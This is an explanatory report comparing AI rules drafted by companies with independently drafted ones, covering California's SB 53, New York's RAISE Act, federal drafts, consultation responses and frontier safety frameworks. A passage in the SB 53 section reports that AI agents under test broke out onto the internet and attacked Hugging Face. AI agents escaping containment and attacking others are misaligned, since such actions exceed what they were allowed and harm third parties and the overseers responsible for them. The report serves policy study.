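# How AI rules drafted by companies differ in substance from independently drafted ones

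## The texts being compared and the parts of an AI rule

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and voluntary commitments that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures and agencies write much of it, and the companies that develop AI systems also write a good deal. These companies publish safety policies for themselves, send lawmakers proposals and objections, and in 2026 drafted complete bills. Legislators, academics and advocacy groups have written their own texts on the same subjects, which readers can compare with the companies' versions.

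A *company draft* is a governance text that an AI company or its trade association wrote, whether or not a legislator later sponsors it. An *independent draft* comes from legislators, officials, academics or civil society, even if companies commented on it. Most texts of both kinds concern *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. US laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them.

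### The kinds of text

In a voluntary framework, a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Companies often call these documents "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes them as lists of risk levels with the precautions planned for each. When it was written, in July 2025, no US law required a developer to publish a framework, and practice varied between companies. Twenty companies also made joint promises of this kind by signing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024.

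A blueprint is advice to lawmakers about what a statute should contain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote one called the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. The Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI texts in *Toward a Federal Framework*, and it includes Anthropic's because the company offered it to legislators and not only as a policy for itself. A model bill supplies statutory language that a legislator could introduce as it stands. In an amendment letter, a company requests particular changes to somebody else's bill. A consultation response answers questions that a government has put to the public, often before any bill exists.

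These forms differ in how much they reveal about their drafters. A blueprint can call for accountability without specifying who may sue whom, but a model bill has to specify this or leave an obvious gap. An amendment letter shows precisely what the company disliked, though it may not mention the provisions the company could accept.

Among independently drafted texts, ordinary bills correspond to companies' model bills, and expert reports correspond to their blueprints. Advocacy groups write letters about the same bills and answer the same consultations as companies do. Voluntary frameworks have no exact independent equivalent, since nobody outside a company can promise how that company will run its tests. The closest equivalents are statements of principle from governments, universities and civil society, and codes of practice such as the one that accompanies the European Union's AI Act.

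### The American frontier bills

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first state or national bill in the United States to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a means of shutdown and submit to third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, and created a state board to oversee compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more openness about companies' safety practices, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

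Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew on that report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December with amendments that moved it closer to the California law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three bills as enacted.

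Congress moved more slowly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which reworked one part of that draft (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September senators were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it combined a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws.

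According to CSIS, the state bills with the heaviest requirements failed, and the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing.

### The parts of a rule

All of these texts, whoever wrote them, can be broken into answers to seven questions.

An AI rule sets out who is covered, what they must do, and who checks compliance. California's SB 53 applies to developers whose models pass a *compute threshold*, a stated number of training operations, and keeps its heavier duties for those with large revenues. The duties include publishing a safety framework. Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits, while SB 53 requires them only to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

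An AI rule's enforcement provisions set out who can punish a company or stop it. Under SB 53, only the state Attorney General may sue, for a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation. New York's Attorney General may also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The power to keep a model off the market is stronger still. SB 1047 included a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the Senate negotiators' draft would let the federal government block unsafe models.

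*Liability* is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It is easy to confuse with punishment, but a state can collect a penalty for a missing report even if nobody was harmed. Phillips-Robins and Singer give the example of SB 1047, which would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled what the bill called critical harms.

An AI rule can override other laws. Lawyers call it *preemption* when a federal law displaces state laws on its subject. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk if they were adopted on or after 1 January 2025, but it gives way to federal law.

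AI rules differ in who can update them. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the main definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change anything. New York gave its regulator *rulemaking power*, the authority to set binding details without another legislative vote.

A text can be strict in one part and lenient in another, which is a good reason not to score whole documents as tough or weak. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, but as Gluck notes, only the California law protects whistleblowers.

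### SB 53 as the baseline

SB 53 is a convenient baseline because later texts follow it closely. The New York law copies its main definitions, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds the same framework in the Illinois law and the June 2026 federal draft. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The central duty is on large frontier developers, each of which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion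 dollars of damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour. The developer must review the framework yearly and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. The statute lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires it to comply with the limit it sets.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make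 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers. The clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, although several of the duties bind smaller ones too.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as scheduled when it was signed (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and remains in force. The first annual public reports on incidents and whistleblowing are due in January 2027. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not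 cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The attack may have fallen outside the law because loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other triggers are about as narrow.

When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it relied on older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The legislature has also passed AI laws beyond SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws setting standards for independent AI audits, which his office described as the nation's first, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

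### Authorship as a matter of degree

SB 53 is an independent draft by the definitions above. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses names three advocacy groups as its source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But the bill's central device, the published safety framework, came from industry. The statute's findings describe such frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and the bill's supporters argued that it required little of large companies beyond what they were already doing.

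Eight business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed California's AI safety bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying weakened the law. The bill gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025, but the final version omitted it. CSIS takes this as a sign that there was no clear agreement on the requirement.

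A legislator may also introduce text that a company wrote, and the official record may not show it. California's bill analyses name a bill's outside source, but a bill in Congress names only members of Congress. Even when sponsors are open about outside help, it can be hard to tell who wrote which clause. Obernolte and Trahan took feedback on their June draft for seven weeks before introducing the FRONTIER Act. According to a statement carried by Capitol Releases, that period led to narrower preemption and sharper auditing provisions. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the result.

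Independent authors have interests and connections of their own. Advocacy groups depend on funders who hold views about AI, and one such funder, the Omidyar Network, is itself listed as a supporter of SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), lists where its contributors went next. One writer now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. Two joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. An adviser went to OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the expert report on which SB 53 is based, went to Anthropic. They all moved after finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, so the moves are not evidence that a company shaped it. But they do show that both kinds of draft come from a small circle of people, which makes a clean contrast between "industry" and "everyone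 else" hard to defend.

### Traps in comparison

It is fairer to compare a company's blueprint with a bill as introduced than with an enacted statute, because the blueprint sets out what the company wanted before any bargaining, while the statute is the result of bargaining. Newsom signed SB 53 after a veto, an expert report and a summer of amendments. If legislators had already made concessions by then, comparing a blueprint with the signed text will make the two sides look closer than they were. The name "the RAISE Act" is also ambiguous, because the bill changed before it was signed. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some releases outright, while the version that Hochul signed in December closely follows California's law.

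The date of a text matters almost as much. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, so a comparison based on that year's statements would give a very different picture of company preferences from one based on later texts. Government positions also change. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House, which had campaigned against AI regulation, briefly considered reviewing models before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. A single document can even describe two versions of a rule. The Senate's analysis of SB 53 lists the final arrangement, in which the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but a page later it prints a statement from Wiener's office describing an earlier one, in which the Attorney General could change the bill's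 scope.

A company may promise more in a voluntary document, which it can soon rewrite, than it would accept in a statute with penalties. Omissions can mislead as well. CSIS finds it surprising that Anthropic's blueprint leaves out security measures for models, but Anthropic's own safety policy contains them, so the omission is poor evidence that the company objects to such measures. Some company frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published framework has risked a penalty in California, which gives it a reason to promise less. A framework from 2024 and one from 2026 may therefore look alike, even though the company that wrote the later one knew it might be examined in court.

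## What thousands of consultation responses show

Many governments publish the responses to their consultations. These responses are useful for comparing drafters, because companies, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens all respond to the same request within the same few weeks. But few respondents write anything like statutory language, so the comparison is mostly of what they ask for.

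### The AI Action Plan consultation

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and accepted responses until 15 March. NITRD, the federal research-coordination programme that hosts the responses, lists 10,068 after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. The White House (2025) took the volume as a sign of deep public interest in AI. But the wording of the request favoured opponents of strict rules. It presented the plan as a way to sustain American "AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, so anyone who wanted strict rules first had to dispute the premise.

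Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, 5 from smaller ones, 4 from venture capital investors, 6 from industry associations, 3 from large companies outside technology, and 11 from academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify each response in the whole set as "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and give it up to two of six outlooks. An "accelerationist", for example, wants speed and little regulation, while a "safety advocate" worries most about catastrophic risk. The model also discarded 485 responses as off-topic, unserious or too vague.

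In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of institution in about 99 percent of cases and on the outlook in about 85 percent, but both could make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues corrected a few errors by hand but did not report how often the model disagreed with human readers. Their findings on particular policies come mainly from the 45 responses, which they picked themselves rather than at random.

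### What companies and advocacy groups asked for

The clearest division was over preemption. Google asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models". OpenAI, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst also wanted preemption, and the Business Software Alliance asked for one harmonised standard in place of rules from 50 states. According to Carvão and colleagues, civil society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states. They quote less evidence for this, only a remark by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that state legislatures had begun to grapple with questions of fairness.

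Respondents disagreed about whether audits should be mandatory. IBM proposed that companies assess high-risk systems voluntarily instead of facing mandatory third-party audits. True Ventures, an investment firm, called the impact assessments that some states were considering a "gut punch to startups". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. The audits it wanted differ from those in the frontier bills. The Leadership Conference was worried about wrongful arrests and refused loans, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law checks how a developer handles catastrophic risk.

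Investors made the strongest statements about liability. True Ventures opposed "onerous liability regimes" that would make developers pay for harms that arise later, and suggested a "SAFETY Act for AI" to limit developers' liability. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and to delay restrictions on developers until there was evidence of misuse. IBM asked for the duties of developers to be clearly separated from those of deployers, the businesses that put a model to use. Civil society groups often recommended legal liability and a formal way for injured people to complain.

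Similar disagreements had appeared in an earlier American consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration on AI accountability. According to Imbue's *ntia rfc analysis*, companies and industry groups generally pushed for self-regulation, while non-profits and academics insisted on enforceable legal standards. Imbue noted exceptions among non-profits whose purpose is to limit government. Imbue is an AI company, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the corporate position out of hostility.

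The best source on the size of the disagreement is a consultation the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Respondents rated their concerns about AI, and the importance of various mandatory requirements, from 1 to 5. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses the ratings from 505 of the 1,216 contributions, excluding those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of the 505.

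The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules. Business respondents rated their importance at 4.18 on average, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions, 4.72 for non-governmental organisations, and 4.76 for a mixed group that included trade unions and public authorities. Businesses were also less worried about AI's dangers, scoring 3.92, while every other group scored 4.39 or more. These differences are statistically solid, and they held up when Tallberg and colleagues examined each question separately. But 4.18 falls between "important" and "very important", so European businesses in 2020 were, on the whole, asking for milder rules rather than no rules.

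The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Tallberg and colleagues estimate that the average business score for the requirements falls from about 4.4 in the country with the weakest commercial AI sector to about 4.1 in the one with the strongest. This fits their expectation that companies with more to gain from an open market will want fewer restrictions on it, though a pattern across countries cannot prove that this is why the companies' scores differ.

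Most non-business respondents were close to the maximum score of 5, so the scale cannot distinguish an organisation that wants some human oversight from one that wants a great deal. The written comments show more of the difference. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a Brussels group that works for undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to judge compliance. Both comments predate ChatGPT and the first draft of the AI Act, so they are about AI regulation in general rather than any particular clause.

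### Disagreement among companies

Companies wanted different things from the Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues separate the older suppliers of business technology, such as IBM, Microsoft and Intel, from the frontier laboratories and internet platforms. The older suppliers argued that customers would not adopt AI unless they trusted it. They favoured documentation, rules in proportion to risk, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. This position makes commercial sense, since a company that sells to banks and hospitals has to reassure cautious buyers. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put more weight on speed, infrastructure and freedom from regulation.

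Anthropic is the exception among the frontier laboratories. It wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It asked the government to build up its own ability to evaluate models and to preserve the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also asked for tighter export controls on computing power and some model weights. Meta opposed such controls on openly released weights.

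Anthropic's position still differed greatly from that of the civil rights groups. The duty it proposed was conditional and limited to national security, and Carvão and colleagues report nothing from its submission about discrimination or compensation. They found that industry respondents in general rarely mentioned discrimination or equity.

Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz complained of "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses", which seems to refer to compute thresholds. According to Carvão and colleagues, large companies supported preemption because they wanted certainty across a national market, while investors supported it to spare startups the cost of compliance.

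These groupings are rough. Carvão and colleagues describe Amazon as an accelerationist in one place and as a supporter of voluntary risk frameworks in another, and they count Intel as a safety advocate largely because it promoted security features in hardware. The European ratings are also a reason to be cautious about treating technology companies as a bloc. Tallberg and colleagues found weak evidence that technology companies were somewhat less worried about AI than other businesses, and no reliable difference in how much regulation they wanted. Technology companies also varied more than other businesses in their answers about AI's dangers.

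### What the "civil society" label covered

The automated part of the Harvard study has a more serious problem, because Carvão and colleagues instructed the model to put all trade associations into "Civil Society", "regardless of the industry they represent". The same category included large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan, Boeing and Pepsi, as well as governments, news outlets and every private individual. The grouping was deliberate, and when the model labelled a non-profit made up of technology companies as Big Tech, the researchers moved it to Civil Society by hand.

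Of the responses kept, 16 were classed as Big Tech, 249 as Small Tech and 9,318 (97 percent) as Civil Society. The Civil Society group includes some letters from trade associations, which are company drafts. One is from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which asked for preemption and voluntary frameworks. Including these letters makes civil society look more like industry than it is, so the measured gap between them is too small.

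The distortion from trade associations is probably modest, because private individuals greatly outnumber them. But this also means that the average "civil society" outlook mostly reflects individuals who chose to write in, and is a poor guide to the views of organisations that draft policy. Among the Civil Society responses, 463 fitted only one of the six outlooks. They offered no detailed recommendations, and their dominant complaint was that AI companies had stolen creative work. The Big Tech figures cover 16 companies whose submissions Carvão and colleagues had already read in full.

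The close reading is less affected by this problem because it treats the six industry associations as part of industry. But the problem still affects its conclusion that the boundary between industry and civil society "may be more porous than assumed". The evidence for this is that Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan and PepsiCo mixed commercial and public concerns, but all three are companies that count as civil society only because of the coding rule. Johnson & Johnson asked for standards that were "voluntary—rather than compulsory", the same phrase that ServiceNow, a software company in the Small Tech group, used in its submission.

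Anyone can correct the count, because Carvão and colleagues have published the data and the model also gave each response a finer tag, such as "Trade Group", "Nonprofit" or "Individual". Moving the trade groups to the industry side and separating out the individuals would give a fairer comparison between company drafts and independent ones.

### Who brings evidence

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, avoid this difficulty by putting trade associations in their own category. To study what evidence each type of commenter gives American regulators, they collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information, and kept only dockets that had led to some government response. After they removed 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, along with mass-mailed letters and files without readable text,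 2,664 comments remained. Part of the collection came from NITRD, so it very likely overlaps with the Action Plan responses and should not count as wholly separate evidence.

Tran and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations from each comment. They tested it against 101 documents they had marked up themselves, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure where 1 means no false or missed items. The final set contained 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites. The researchers then used a statistical model to compare commenters, controlling for comment length and for differences between dockets and between organisations.

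Tran and colleagues estimate that a business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nine or ten. The table gives the citation rate for each group, with business set at 1. An asterisk marks a rate that is not reliably different from the business rate.

| Type of commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
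|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

A trade association cites legal sources more than three times as often as a firm does and government documents more than twice as often, but cites research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write from experience and informal sources while their associations make legal arguments to regulators. If they are right, someone who reads only company letters will underestimate how carefully the industry has worked out its legal case.

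The low business figures also lead Tran and colleagues to doubt that comments alone amount to *information capture*, in which well-resourced companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material that nobody else can match. If companies were doing this through public comments, they should cite more technical literature than other commenters, but they cite less. They also don't stand out for citing themselves. More than half of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation had cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

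The argument has some gaps. Information capture is a theory about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. Business was also the largest group, with 709 comments, even without the trade associations that represent it. Counting citations misses information that has no citation, such as an engineer's account of how a company tests its own models, which a regulator may not be able to get elsewhere. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so their doubt applies only to the consultation comments.

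Tran and colleagues also describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker, because these organisations cite many kinds of source. This reading is generous, since an advocacy group can cite court cases, journal articles and government reports that all support one conclusion, and the study did not record what each comment argued for. A smaller puzzle is that the table for one of their models lists only 26 dockets, not 40. This discrepancy is unlikely to overturn the finding that businesses and civil society differ in how much they cite, because the difference is large.

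### Whose concerns reached the plan

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, with the letters that people had sent in. It used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify the main topics among individuals, academics and the private sector. Individuals wrote mostly about the effects of AI on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The topics in the final plan resembled those of the private sector, chiefly security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

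Companies may have shaped the plan, but the same resemblance would appear if the administration had already made up its mind. President Trump's order of January 2025 had set American leadership as the goal, and the February request repeated it, so companies that wanted a hearing had reason to write about the same things. Topic modelling also cannot separate support from opposition, since letters for and against developer liability use much the same words.

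A comment that officials acknowledge may still not change the rule. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that the binding text of the rule did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Agencies often cite a comment in order to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court. To trace influence, researchers need successive versions of a text and some record of who asked for each change.

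The number of letters on each side is no better a guide, because consultations are not polls and the mix of respondents depends on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines consultations in three countries. In Australia, individuals supplied 36 percent of the responses, firms about 24 percent and non-profit groups about 14 percent. The proportions differed considerably between the countries, which the paper attributes to outreach, the design of each consultation and local worries about AI.

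### The People's AI Action Plan

Many civil society groups expected to dislike the White House plan and prepared an answer in advance. In July 2025 a coalition of more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation that helped lead the effort, lists trade unions, environmental groups, consumer advocates and writers among the members. By March 2026 the coalition had grown to more than 130 organisations, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *People's AI Action Plan*.

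The coalition's statement covers different subjects from the companies' submissions, so the two sides were often not proposing stricter and looser versions of the same rule. The coalition wants AI policy to deliver good jobs, clean air and water, affordable energy and safe online spaces for children. It also wants teachers, nurses, workers and parents to decide how institutions use AI, including whether to use some systems at all. The companies had written mainly about preemption, infrastructure, exports and competition with China.

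The statement has very little of the detail a law would need. It leaves the "concrete pathways" to the work of the member organisations, and Common Dreams described the coalition's website as a collection of its members' campaigns and reports. Some of those members are much more specific. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* calls for structural separation, which would stop one company from owning several layers of the AI business. It also calls for dominant firms to give others fair access to computing power, and for customers to be able to move their data between cloud services. A coalition that includes both nurses and antitrust campaigners can agree on general aims more easily than on the wording of a law.

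The companies' submissions are not much closer to statutory text. Google asked for preemption without specifying which state laws "affect" frontier models or how long Congress should override them. A broad reading of "affect" could remove ordinary consumer protection and injury claims along with SB 53. The federal draft of June 2026 was narrower. Anthropic proposed required testing without specifying who would run the tests, which developers they would cover or what would happen to a company whose model failed, so two organisations could endorse "mandatory testing" in a consultation and then draft very different bills.

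## Ethics principles and voluntary safety frameworks by type of author

Before there were frontier AI bills, companies, governments and advocacy groups published statements of AI ethics. These statements cover whatever subjects their authors choose, unlike consultation responses. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares types of author by the subjects they chose.

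### Ethics statements from 2016 to 2019

Schiff and colleagues collected 112 documents from 25 countries: 54 from public bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a category in which they included universities and professional associations. Two researchers read each document and settled their disagreements. They scored each of 25 topics 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed in depth. They also rated how open each document's drafting was and how closely its authors engaged with law.

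Company documents covered 12 topics on average, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for public bodies. About three-quarters of the company documents came from a closed process, typically one organisation writing alone, while about three-quarters of the public ones came from a more open process. More than half of the public documents discussed how a particular law applied to AI, but only a third of the NGO documents and a fifth of the company documents did.

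Authors of all kinds wrote most about social responsibility, transparency, fairness, privacy and safety. Companies gave relatively more attention to problems with "ostensible technical fixes", such as biased algorithms. NGOs wrote more than companies about accountability, misuse and misinformation, and governments put more weight on unemployment and economic growth.

Companies may have covered fewer topics partly because their documents were shorter, averaging 14 pages against 46 for NGOs and 39 for public bodies. Schiff and colleagues found that all three groups discussed the topics they did cover in similar depth.

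According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarises earlier work by the same team, private organisations mostly promoted self-regulation to pre-empt strict rules. Such a motive is hard to establish from a text. In 2021 Schiff and colleagues offered it only as one possibility, alongside the simpler explanation that companies were writing for their customers.

All 112 documents predate ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on later ones. The team had also wanted to record whether each author proposed monitoring, and by whom, but found that the documents discussed it too rarely and too vaguely to score. Companies later addressed monitoring in their safety frameworks, beginning with Anthropic's in September 2023.

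### What independent assessors look for

The most detailed independent assessment of these frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. The paper takes its criteria from a scheme based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under this scheme, a company first states its *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of a given harm it will accept. It then picks measurable signs of danger, such as a test result, and pairs each with a required level of protection. If a model shows one of these signs before the matching protection is ready, the company pauses. People who are not responsible for the product's success challenge and audit these decisions.

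Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest total, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best provision for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The totals are low partly because the standard is deliberately aspirational. They also measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Differences between parts of a framework are more informative than the totals.

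The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent grades. In June 2026 the institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies. The experts graded the companies against absolute standards but chose for themselves how to weigh each indicator. The table compares the two assessments for five leading developers.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
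|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |

The similar ranking is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Both assessments are independent of the companies, but neither comes from a neutral party. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one panel member founded Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53.

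### Who sets the danger thresholds

Each company sets its own risk tolerance, and the thresholds differ widely. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost none that mentioned outside guidance. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its financial figure is at least a hundred times the billion dollars in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

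Companies also have to say which abilities make a model dangerous. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) without saying how much help is significant. A few are more exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

Some thresholds depend on the risks that competitors' models already pose. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a danger that another company's model already poses may not count. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors have already created. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across companies, since each company that relaxes its protections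 gives the others grounds to do the same.

### Who decides and who verifies

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for how well they describe their release decisions. Executives usually make the final decision, however. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but under the company's framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." A committee of OpenAI's board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, under the 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together.

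Only Anthropic had a clearly described executive for this kind of risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, did much better on several of these points. It has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly external audits. However, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also suggest that companies not at the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

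The frameworks were weaker on verification than on decision-making. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether its conclusions were right. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

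Anthropic's 2026 policy added public Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain why the company thinks it can keep developing and releasing its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI write that independent review of a report is compulsory only if a model passes a very high capability bar and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund respond that a promise to use such organisations would help create them.

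### Who may change the text

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and most expect to. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists plans for periodic revision among the features these policies share. Revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but outsiders need to know whether a new version corrects a mistake or drops an inconvenient promise.

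Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind initially defined one threshold as roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, then replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also removed the names of the three councils that oversaw its decisions. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

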